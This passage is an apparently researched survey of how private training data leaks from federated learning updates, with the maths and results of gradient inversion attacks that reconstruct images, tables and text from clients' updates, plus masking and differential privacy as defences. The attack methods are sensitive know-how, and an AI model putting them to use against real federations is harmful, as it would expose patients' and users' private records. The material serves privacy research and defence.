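# Leakage of training data from federated learning updates, and how much masking hides

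## Federated learning and what the server sees

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, called clients, without first gathering the data in one place. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends each client a copy of the current model. The client trains the copy on its own data and returns only the resulting changes, which the server merges into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for photos and typed text on phones. This data would improve an app's predictions but may include passwords and private messages.

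A typical round of federated learning has hundreds to thousands of clients when the clients are phones or other small devices ("cross-device"), and five to ten when they are institutions such as hospitals ("cross-silo"), according to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025). Smaller rounds give each client less privacy because there are fewer others to hide among.

### One round of training

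Suppose N clients take part in round t, and client i holds a dataset $D_i$. The current model is a vector $\theta^{(t)}$ of d weights, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The larger of the two networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had d = 1,663,370. Training lowers the loss $\ell$, which measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss slightly.

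The server sends $\theta^{(t)}$ to the clients, and client i answers with an update $x_i$, a vector of d numbers. In FedSGD, the simpler of the two standard algorithms, the update is the average gradient over a batch of B local examples:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \nabla \ell(\theta^{(t)}; b), \qquad \theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. FedAvg asks more of the client. It sets $w = \theta^{(t)}$, then repeats $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla\ell(w; b)$ batch by batch, for E passes over its data, and sends the total change:

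$$x_i = w - \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i .$$

The server weights each update by the client's share of the examples. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it sends its update. This extra local work saves communication, which is the bottleneck on a phone. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with it than with FedSGD.

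FedAvg also changes what the server can see. If a client takes one step, its update is $-\eta$ times a gradient, and a server that knows $\eta$ can recover the gradient. If the client takes 240 steps, the server sees the weights before the first step and after the last, but none in between. Zhao and colleagues consider this a real, though unintended, gain in privacy.

### Why keeping the data at home settles little

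In both algorithms the raw data stays with the client, but the update is computed from that data. McMahan and colleagues noted that, by the data processing inequality, an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and they expected it to contain much less. The inequality doesn't guarantee this, because an update containing all the information in the data would also satisfy it.

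A federated learning update can directly reveal which words a user typed if the model is a language model with a bag-of-words input, which has one input per word in the vocabulary. The gradient for the weights attached to a word scales with that word's input, so the update is exactly zero for words the user never typed, and the server can tell from the non-zero entries which words they did type. Updates from denser models are harder to read this way, but attackers have other methods, chiefly gradient inversion, which reconstructs training examples from an update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, states that the baseline method carries no formal guarantee of privacy.

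Training data for Gboard, Google's own keyboard, no longer stays on the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload the training data itself, encrypted, instead of gradients. Only a trusted execution environment can decrypt the data. This is a sealed part of a server's processor that shields its memory from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it runs. A public log lists the permitted programs before any phone uploads. The 2019 survey strongly favored sending gradients to such hardware over sending raw examples, because less data would be exposed if the hardware failed, and the Gboard team concedes that current hardware of this kind has known limitations. However, outsiders can now check what the server does with the data, which they could not do before.

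The location of the data is therefore a poor guide to privacy, which depends on how much a particular party can work out from what it receives. In the older design, or in any federation without such hardware, the server receives an update.

### Who attacks

The server is the best-placed attacker. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and tries to infer what it can from what it receives. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), such a server does not change the model, the loss, the training procedure or the clients' software. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues explain that the assumption represents an intruder who can store everything that arrives at the server but cannot deploy new code there. Besides the updates, the server knows $\theta^{(t)}$, which it sent out, and, according to *GUIDE* (2025),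 the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps. It often also has a public dataset that resembles the clients' data. Clients cannot detect the attack, because the server does nothing unusual.

A malicious server departs from the protocol, for example by sending clients altered models. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) found in *Dealing Doubt* that honest-but-curious attackers generally recover single images well but struggle with larger batches, while malicious attackers can scale to batches of any size. However, a client that inspects the model or its own gradients may notice the tampering.

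Papers disagree about which servers count as honest-but-curious. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), the server prescribes an architecture with extra trainable components that make the clients' images easier to recover. The paper still classes this server as honest-but-curious, because it fixes the design openly before training and the components also improve the model. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which an honest server does not modify the architecture to suit its attack. The disagreement is about the server's motive for choosing the architecture, which a client cannot observe. A claim of safety against an honest-but-curious server is therefore of little use to a reader who doesn't know who chose the model.

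Clients can attack too, alone or with the server. Suppose the server learns only the sum of the updates, and a set T of clients hand over their own. Subtraction gives

$$\sum_{i \notin T} x_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i - \sum_{i \in T} x_i ,$$

so each colluder thins the crowd by one, and N − 1 colluders leave the victim's update bare. Elkordy and colleagues report that protocols which hide individual updates commonly assume that at most half the clients collude. A malicious server need not recruit anyone if it can enrol fake devices. A client acting alone sees less, though more than one might expect: if it receives the model in two consecutive rounds, the difference between the two is the average update, up to a known scale. Zhao and colleagues treat clients who send false updates mainly as a danger to the model's quality, whereas *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) concerns clients who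 do so in order to reconstruct other people's data.

The last attacker is an outside observer, who has only the finished model. Many people may be in this position, because a keyboard model can end up on hundreds of millions of devices, and anyone who fully compromises one of them can read the weights. A system can offer a much stronger guarantee against this observer than against the server's administrator, so a privacy claim has to specify which attacker it covers.

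### What the attacker wants

Reconstruction attacks aim to recover the training examples themselves, such as a photo or a sentence. Membership inference aims to determine whether a given record or update was part of what the clients sent. If the model is for patients with a particular disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. An attacker may also want to learn a property of a client's data as a whole, such as the sex or race of the people in it. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* outlines a method in which the attacker assembles some datasets with the property and some without, passes them through the global model, and compares the gradients they produce. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) includes an attack that infers participants' properties from the global model even when individual updates are hidden and the server sees only their sums.

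Reconstructing a training record is harder than telling whether it was in the training data. Anyone who can reconstruct a record can also tell whether it was there, but the reverse isn't always true. A defence that defeats every membership test on a record therefore also prevents its reconstruction.

### Five things called masking

A mask is anything a client applies to its update before sending it, so as to hide it. The word covers operations with little in common:

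- Cancelling masks: clients agree in pairs on random vectors, which one adds and the other subtracts, so that the vectors vanish from the sum and the server learns the sum alone (secure aggregation).
- Noise: the client adds random numbers that do not cancel, so both its update and the sum reach the server blurred.
- Dropping coordinates: the client sends some of the d entries and replaces the others with zero.
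- Partial encryption: the client encrypts the entries it considers most revealing and sends the rest in the clear.
- Full encryption: the client encrypts every entry under a scheme that allows addition of encrypted numbers, with a decryption key that the server does not hold alone.

Encryption and masks that cancel out don't change the trained model, apart from rounding. Adding noise or dropping coordinates does change it, so using these methods means trading accuracy against privacy.

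### Measuring a leak on average

Two yardsticks recur in the literature. Mutual information is the average amount that seeing one quantity tells about another. For a secret X and an observation Y,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about X, before and after seeing Y. The result is in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. It is zero exactly when Y has no bearing on X, and it equals H(X) when Y gives X away completely. Elkordy and colleagues use it to ask what a run of T rounds reveals about client i to a server that sees only averages: they study $I(D_i; \bar{x}^{(1)}, \dots, \bar{x}^{(T)})$, with $\bar{x}^{(t)}$ the average update in round t.

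Mutual information measures average leakage, so it can be small even when a system occasionally reveals a whole record. Suppose every value of a 20-bit record is equally likely, and a faulty system prints the whole record one time in a thousand and nothing otherwise. The mutual information is 20/1000 = 0.02 bits, which looks like excellent privacy. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) makes the general point that a bound on mutual information allows rare disclosures of any size. Mutual information also depends on an assumed distribution for the data, which in practice nobody knows.

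### Differential privacy as a limit on tests

Differential privacy avoids both problems, at the cost of being harder to achieve. It is a property of a randomised procedure M and needs no assumption about the data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

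A small ε means that no output is much more likely with one dataset than with the other. The δ allows for rare failures, so the faulty system above satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that publishing one random record out of n in full would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n, which is why practitioners set δ far below 1/n.

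The definition is easier to grasp as a statement about an attacker who must decide, from the output, whether the input was D or D′. The attacker can raise a false alarm (answer D′ when the truth is D) or miss a detection (answer D when the truth is D′). Sarwate and colleagues show that the guarantee is equivalent to two inequalities on the rates of these errors, for every possible test:

$$P_{FA} + e^{\varepsilon} P_{MD} \ge 1-\delta, \qquad e^{\varepsilon} P_{FA} + P_{MD} \ge 1-\delta .$$

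Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a test for whether a person's data was used, with false-alarm rate α, detects that person with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$ (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019, *Gaussian Differential Privacy*). With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker detects the person at most 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% for blind guessing.

Larger values of ε need more careful interpretation. In the 2024 paper, Daly and colleagues list more than thirty Gboard language models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. At 13.69 the inequalities allow a nearly perfect test, but such a test may not exist, because any procedure satisfies many pairs (ε, δ) and each pair bounds only part of the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Dong and colleagues suggest describing the whole trade-off by a single number μ, which means that detecting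 a person is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, a bell curve centred at 0 from one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. Google also states its weakest guarantee in a related unit, ρ = 1.86. For Gaussian noise ρ = μ²/2, so μ is about 1.93, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate succeeds at most about 35% of the time. That protection is weak, but much better than none. All of these guarantees apply to attackers who see the released models, and they assume that the server adds the noise honestly.

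"One person's data" can mean a single training example or everything one client holds. If D and D′ differ by a single example, the figure greatly overstates the protection for a client with thousands of examples. Federated learning usually calls for the stronger version, in which D and D′ differ by all of one client's data.

Differential privacy also offers weaker protection when records are correlated, as among friends in a social network. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, proved that differential privacy is closely tied to a bound on $I(X_i; Y \mid X^{-i})$, the information the output Y gives about record i to someone who already knows all the other records, in the worst case over all data distributions. If records are correlated, the output may reveal a lot about one person through other people's records to an attacker who knows less, and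 the definition does not count that as a leak.

None of this protects a client from the server. Local differential privacy does, by applying the same inequality to each client's message, with D and D′ standing for any two datasets that client might hold. The client therefore needs to trust nobody. Because each client's own noise must be enough to protect it, useful results require very large numbers of participants; *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* cites a deployment at Snap with up to a billion. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that when clients add less noise and rely on secure aggregation to pool it, the noise on any one update is typically too small for a meaningful local guarantee.

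## Reconstructing training data from an unmasked update

A client that applies no mask sends the server its update unaltered. In FedSGD that update is the gradient of the loss on the client's batch, and the server knows the model that produced it, so only the data is unknown. For some networks the server can solve for the data exactly, in the simplest case with one division, while for others it has to search for data that would have given the same gradient.

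### Dividing one gradient by another

The simplest case is a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input number. Write u for the input, such as the pixels of a photo or the fields of a patient's record, since $x_i$ already stands for an update. A neuron has weights w and a bias β, which is a constant it adds. It computes $z = w\cdot u + \beta$ and passes on f(z), where f is often the ReLU function, max(0, z). The loss depends on w and β only through z. If r is the rate at which the loss changes with z, the chain rule gives

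$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = r\,u, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \beta} = r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{\partial \ell/\partial w}{\partial \ell/\partial \beta}.$$

For a single neuron, the weight gradient is the bias gradient times the input, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the input. *SSGD* (2020) gives this derivation and attributes it to Phong and colleagues.

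Suppose a client has an input u = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and the model has weights w = (1, 2, −1) and bias β = 0.5. Then z = 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the correct answer is y = 1 and the loss is the squared error (2 − 1)², the derivative of the loss with respect to z is r = 2 × (2 − 1) = 2. The client sends the weight gradient (0.4, 1.8, 1.0) and the bias gradient 2. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover u = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). It can then run u through its own copy of the model, get the output 2, and solve 2 × (2 − y) = 2 to find y = 1.

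The division fails only if r is zero, for instance because z was negative and ReLU switched the neuron off. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that the gradients determine the input to any fully connected layer with a bias, whatever comes before or after it, as long as at least one r in the layer is not zero. If the network starts with fully connected layers, the server can work back through them to the original data. If the layer is near the end of an image network, as it often is, the server gets the features that the earlier layers extracted from the image.

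With several examples in the batch, the client sends averages, and the division returns a mixture:

$$\frac{\partial \ell/\partial w}{\partial \ell/\partial \beta} = \frac{\sum_b r_b\,u_b}{\sum_b r_b}.$$

The sums run over the examples that activate the neuron. Say the example above also has a second input, u′ = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), for which z = 1. If its correct answer is 1.5, its r is −1, and the averaged gradients are (−0.1, 0.85, 0.35) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (−0.2, 1.7, 0.7), or 2u − u′. An attacker who knows that all inputs lie between 0 and 1 can tell that this is not a real record. If the correct answer is 0 instead, r is 2 for both inputs, and the division gives their average, (0.4, 0.5, 0.4), which looks like a real record but isn't one.

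Labels are easier to recover than inputs when the network is a classifier. A classifier usually outputs a probability $p_k$ for each class k, and the standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class k is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for any other, so only the correct class has a negative derivative. For example, if the probabilities are (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and the first class is correct, the derivatives are (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) uses this pattern to extract the label of a single example with certainty.

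### Searching for data with the same gradient

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, so division alone doesn't return the picture. In Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, the attacker instead guesses the data and improves the guess. This method, called gradient matching, works as follows:

1. Fill a dummy image u′ and a dummy label y′ with random numbers.
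2. Compute the gradient that they would produce on the model the server sent out.
3. Measure the distance between this gradient and the one the client sent.
4. Adjust u′ and y′ to reduce the distance, and repeat.

In symbols, with $x_i$ the observed gradient, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{u',\,y'} \;\big\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta; u', y') - x_i \big\rVert^2 .$$

The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the data changes. Step 4 needs the derivative of a gradient, so the network has to be smooth. Zhu, Liu and Han replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, which is smooth, and removed the strides, which make a filter skip pixels. They tested networks with random weights on digits, small photos, house numbers and faces. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on all four, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method.

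"Deep Leakage from Gradients" tested text reconstruction on BERT, a language model. Words can't be adjusted gradually, so the attack searched over the vectors that represent them, then replaced each result with the word whose vector was closest. After 30 rounds of adjustment, three sentences from a conference website were almost fully legible.

Reconstructing a batch of images was harder than reconstructing a single image. Eight images can appear in 8! = 40,320 orders, and every order gives the same averaged gradient, so the search has no single solution to converge on. Updating one image at a time made the search stable, though larger batches still took more steps.

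Geiping and colleagues changed the distance. A gradient has a length and a direction. They argued that the length mostly reflects how well the model already handles the example, whereas the direction carries information about what the example is. They therefore maximised the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which ignores length:

$$\min_{u' \in [0,1]^n} \; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla \ell(\theta; u', y),\, x_i\rangle}{\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta; u', y)\rVert\,\lVert x_i\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(u') .$$

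TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It steers the search away from speckled images, which real photos rarely resemble, and α sets its weight. The attacker uses cosine similarity here as a search target, which is separate from its use as a score for how well a mask protects an update.

The two distances did well in different places. Geiping and colleagues measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score for how close two images are. For pixels between 0 and 1, a PSNR of 10 means a mean squared error of 0.1, and 20 means 0.01. Their averages over 100 small photos were:

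| Network | Squared distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, random weights | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet with ReLU, random weights | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet with ReLU, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The squared distance is far better in the top row, which is close to the 2019 setting, and worse in the others. The early success therefore depended heavily on smooth, untrained networks. The comparison also changes the optimiser, so the distance may not explain the whole difference. PSNR is a rough guide, because Geiping and colleagues found that images from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one, despite their lower score.

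They also recovered recognisable photos from updates to a much deeper trained network, ResNet-152. The amount that leaked varied from photo to photo. Two pictures of a fish came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan showed almost nothing usable. Some reconstructions included typical features of the class, such as bluer feathers on a bird, which came from what the network had learned in training and not from the client's picture.

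Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, describe most later work of this kind as one template, with a choice of distance and of penalty for unrealistic images. They also prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes that the search has only one minimum. A batch with two or more different images has more than one, because swapping the images gives an equally good solution, so the bound is at most a guide to the error near one solution.

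In some attacks, the attacker searches over the inputs of a pre-trained image generator instead of searching freely over pixels. The results look sharp, but Guo and colleagues found that these attacks recover only the general content of an image, not the original. So a clear face from such an attack may be one the generator made up.

Gradient matching has a milder form of this weakness. The search can stop at data that fits the gradient fairly well but is wrong, and the attacker has no way to tell. Several recent methods calculate whole batches exactly from what an honest-but-curious server receives, which contradicts Guo and colleagues' description of recovery by direct calculation as requiring a malicious server.

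### Unmixing a whole batch at once

Suppose the first layer is fully connected, with m neurons and ReLU. Stack the batch in a matrix U with one row per example, and put the corresponding values of r, including the factor 1/B from averaging, in a matrix R with one row per neuron and one column per example. The weight gradient of the whole layer is then a product:

$$G = R\,U .$$

If the batch is smaller than both the number of neurons and the number of input features, the server can split G into two thin factors, G = LM, with a standard singular value decomposition. Infinitely many such splits exist, because $(LQ)(Q^{-1}M) = G$ for any invertible matrix Q. To recover the true R and U, the server has to find the particular Q that gives them.

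The zeros that ReLU produces help identify the right Q. A neuron that an example doesn't activate has r = 0 for that example, so about half of the entries of R are exactly zero. A wrong Q blends the columns of R, and a blend of two columns is normally zero only where both columns are zero, which is about a quarter of the entries. The right columns are therefore the ones with the most zeros.

*SPEAR* (2024) was the first method to recover whole batches of more than one example exactly. The attacker picks B − 1 neurons at random. If one example activated none of them, those neurons determine that example's column of Q except for its length. When half of Q's entries are zero, each guess works with a probability of about $B/2^{B-1}$, or one in 670,000 for a batch of 25 and one in $6\times 10^{27}$ for a batch of 100. The method recovers batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photos and becomes impractical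 beyond that.

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the guessing with a search based on dictionary learning, the problem of finding a few hidden vectors whose sparse combinations explain the data, for which good algorithms already exist. The attacker looks for directions q of length 1 that minimise the sum of the absolute values of Lq. This sum changes gradually, unlike a count of non-zero entries, so ordinary descent can reduce it. Lq still tends to have many zeros where the sum is low. The search starts from a million random directions and takes 500 steps from each. The attacker then uses the bias gradient to find the length of each column. Finally, the attacker runs the recovered examples through the layer and checks that each neuron is on exactly where R is non-zero.

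The size of the batch that this can handle depends on the width of the layer. With small colour photos (CIFAR-10), the attack had these success rates, where success means a near-perfect average PSNR above 90:

- 200 neurons: 95% of batches of 20, and 25% of batches of 30.
- 1,000 neurons: 100% of batches of 65, 41% of batches of 100, and none of 150.
- 4,000 neurons: 100% of batches of 150, and 7% of batches of 210. A different optimiser raised the last figure to 77%.

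A wider layer, which usually makes a model more capable, exposes more of the batch. The attack also succeeded 92% of the time on FedAvg updates from 15 passes over 150 photos in mini-batches of 30, though success there required only an average PSNR above 25. If the layer is deeper in the network, the method recovers the features that enter it, as division does.

### Peeling off one example at a time

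If only one example in a batch activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that example. Earlier attacks recovered only these examples. A neuron activates for inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate an example only if that example is at a corner of the batch, where such a boundary can separate it from all the others. These attacks therefore could not recover examples in the middle of the batch.

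*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) presents a way past this limit. The server recovers an example that is the only one active at some neuron, uses its own copy of the model to compute that example's contribution to every neuron, and subtracts it from the update. Neurons that had two active examples may now have one, so the server divides again, and removing the corner examples turns others into corners.

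In the worked example, the mixed gradients of the two inputs were (−0.1, 0.85, 0.35) and 0.5. Suppose another neuron in the layer reveals u, and that r is still 2 for u at the mixed neuron. Because the batch has two examples, u contributes half of (0.4, 1.8, 1.0) and half of 2. Subtracting these leaves (−0.3, −0.05, −0.15) and −0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), which is exactly u′.

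The same procedure decodes Luby transform codes, which protect data sent over unreliable channels. In these codes, each transmitted bit combines a random selection of message bits, and the receiver starts with the transmitted bits that contain only one message bit.

The server has to check each candidate before subtracting it, because subtracting a false example would corrupt every later recovery. It tries every possible label, computes the bias gradient that the candidate would produce with that label, and compares the result with the observed one. They match only if the candidate is a real example, rather than a mixture, and the label is its true one. The check therefore also reveals the label, and the server can confirm a recovery without reference data.

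Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested an honest-but-curious server against a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and one round of FedSGD. The average share of the batch that the server recovered was:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photos) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
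| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The main result, reconstructing 94 to 100% of each batch at sizes up to 128, holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for the other datasets. The abstract describes the network as "honestly trained", but the tests used random starting weights, so they don't show what happens later in training. They also used 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than training normally needs and helps an attack that depends on exact subtraction. The method does not yet cover FedAvg or networks that begin with convolutions.

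The attack needs some neurons that rarely switch on. If each of 100 examples activated a neuron with probability one half, only about one neuron in $10^{28}$ would have a single active example, and the process would never start. In real data, many neurons respond to features the examples share, and a few respond only to unusual examples. In one batch of 256 that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi followed, five rounds of peeling removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples, or 24% of the batch, before the process stalled. The unusual examples came out first, such as photos much darker than the rest. An average recovery rate therefore understates the risk for a client whose data is unlike the rest of the batch.

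### Certifying records in a table

An attacker can check whether a reconstructed image looks like a real photo, but can't judge a row of numbers, such as age, income and working hours, by its appearance, as the false record (0.4, 0.5, 0.4) above showed. SPEAR++ also needs a batch smaller than the number of features, which is restrictive for tables because they often have few columns and many rows. For these reasons, tables have a reputation for being safer than images.

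Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, showed that a malicious server can recover tables and know that it has done so. The server sets the weights but keeps the architecture. It gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights w but a different bias, so that each neuron switches on when w·u exceeds a different threshold. Suppose three records have w·u equal to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. A neuron with threshold 0.5 responds to the last two, and a neuron with threshold 0.9 responds only to the last. After rescaling, the difference between their gradients contains only the record at 0.7, which the server recovers by dividing as before. The record at 1.1 cancels exactly because the server picks the later weights so that each neuron's effect on the output is the same for every record.

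The gap between two thresholds may hold several records. To check, the server splits the gap into smaller ones in the next round and redraws the weights of the last layer, which changes the multiplier r for each record. A record alone in a new gap contributes the same vector as before, but scaled. Two records that are still together contribute a mixture with new proportions, which points in a new direction. The server then tests whether the old vector is a linear combination of the new ones. Diana and colleagues proved that if it is, each non-empty new gap holds exactly one record with probability 1. The proof assumes that the records in a gap are linearly independent.

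In a test on 2,048 records of US income data, the server recovered every record in 11 rounds and had certified them all by the twelfth. The network had 1,000 neurons in its first layer, and the client used all its data in each FedSGD update. The best earlier attack of this type needed 20 rounds, even when the attacker knew in advance how close together the records were. After four rounds, the earlier attack had found nearly 1,000 true records, mixed with about 430 false ones that the attacker could not pick out.

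The attack needs the same client to return with the same data for about a dozen rounds. This is plausible for a hospital but much less so for a phone, which may take part only once.

### Getting from features back to the picture

Division gives the server the features that enter a fully connected layer, but in a convolutional network, earlier layers have already transformed the image into those features. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the image itself, again with a malicious server that alters the weights but not the architecture. The server first separates the examples with staggered thresholds, as in the attack on tables, and recovers each one's features. It then has to undo the earlier layers, but ReLU has erased part of the information and there may be fewer features than pixels, so many different images could produce the same features.

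Gong and colleagues choose the simplest of these pictures. A photo can be written as a sum of wave patterns, most of which have a weight near zero, so the server looks for the picture with the smallest total weight that still agrees with the recovered features. This is a standard problem called the Lasso. To keep enough information in the features, the server fills the first layer with random weights and sets the later convolutional layers to pass their input on almost unchanged.

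On a four-layer convolutional network and ImageNet photos, ARES reached an average PSNR of 105 with batches of 32, 91 with 64 and 42 with 256. An earlier attack that separates the examples in the same way but doesn't invert the layers scored between 15 and 17. Both attacks isolated about the same share of examples, so nearly all the improvement comes from reconstructing the images from their features.

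### Recovering text from a transformer

Language models mostly use another architecture, the transformer, and the method with zeros from ReLU doesn't carry over directly. The mixing formula does. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector of h numbers, its embedding. The first attention layer multiplies these vectors by several weight matrices, among them the query matrix $W_Q$. If Z has one row per token in the batch, the gradient is

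$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial (Z W_Q)} .$$

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the batch's token vectors. If the batch contains n tokens and n is smaller than h, the columns normally span an n-dimensional subspace of the h-dimensional space, which contains every token vector in the batch. The vector for a token that the client didn't use almost certainly lies outside this subspace.

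*DAGER* (2024) recovers text by testing every word in the vocabulary against the update. The attacker measures the distance from each word's vector to the subspace spanned by the first layer's gradient, and keeps the words whose distance is practically zero. The attacker then builds whole sentences from those words and tests them in the same way on the second layer. Checking every entry is possible because the vocabulary is finite, but it would be impossible for pixels.

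The test fails when the gradient is slightly wrong, because no vector then lies exactly in the slice. It is also hard to apply to some encoder models, in which every token's representation depends on the whole text. In a decoder, which generates text from left to right, a token depends only on those before it, so the attacker can extend a sentence one token at a time. In an encoder whose embeddings don't carry the position, the first layer reveals the tokens but not their order. Two texts of 16 tokens would leave about $10^{35}$ arrangements to try.

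*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the yes-or-no test with a search. The attacker starts from random vectors and moves them to reduce their distance to the slice, summed over the first 15 layers so that many weak signals can outweigh an error in one. The attacker repeats the search from 500 starting points, then replaces each resulting vector with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. The search works token by token for decoders, but for encoders it has to adjust the whole batch together, and the vectors tend to settle on copies of the same text. *TIGER* prevented this by adding a second term to the search's objective, which requires the recovered vectors to fill the whole slice. Without this term, the share of words recovered fell from 72% to 41%.

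They scored the results by ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between the recovered and the original tokens on a scale from 0 to 100. For Gemma-3-4B, a decoder with about four billion weights, and texts of 16 tokens:

| Noise added to each gradient entry | DAGER, 1 text | TIGER, 1 text | DAGER, 8 texts | TIGER, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| Standard deviation 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
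| Standard deviation 10⁻³ | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

Storing the gradient in a 16-bit format without adding noise also reduced DAGER's score to zero, while TIGER lost only about five points, so a defence may stop one attack because a step in that attack is brittle. However, the noise in these tests is not a calibrated defence. Kalikman and colleagues leave to future work how it interacts with clipping, which limits the length of an update before the client adds noise. Their results therefore don't show that a stated differential privacy guarantee has failed.

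On EmbeddingGemma-300M, an encoder, the attack recovered 60% of the words from 16 texts of 16 tokens each. LAMP, an older method that combines gradient matching with a language model, recovered 23%. The attack was less reliable at recovering word order. For a single text of 256 tokens, it scored 64.5 on the words alone and 26.5 when their order counted.

The attacker must know the number of texts and their lengths, but not the labels. The method stops working as the number of tokens in the batch approaches h, because the slice grows to fill the whole space. Every word in the vocabulary then lies inside the slice, so the distance no longer distinguishes the client's words from any others.

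## When reconstruction works in practice

Most of the attacks described so far worked under conditions their inventors chose, usually a single gradient step and often a small batch or a network with random weights. Whether they would work on an ordinary federation matters to the people who run one. Two healthcare providers in Sweden used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports that the Swedish privacy regulator concluded the shared weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and that the project went no further. Researchers who have tested the attacks in more realistic settings disagree about how much of the threat remains.

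### The main evaluations

Two evaluations appeared in August 2025 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Both titles begin with "SoK", short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of paper that organises existing research on a topic.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, tested gradient matching by an honest-but-curious server and concluded that the attacks are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They used small photos (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and ImageNet, with batches of 1 to 100 images and resolutions up to 512 × 512. Most tests used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. Their main score was LPIPS, which compares the features a trained network extracts from two images. Identical images score 0, and Du and colleagues treat a reconstruction that scores above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

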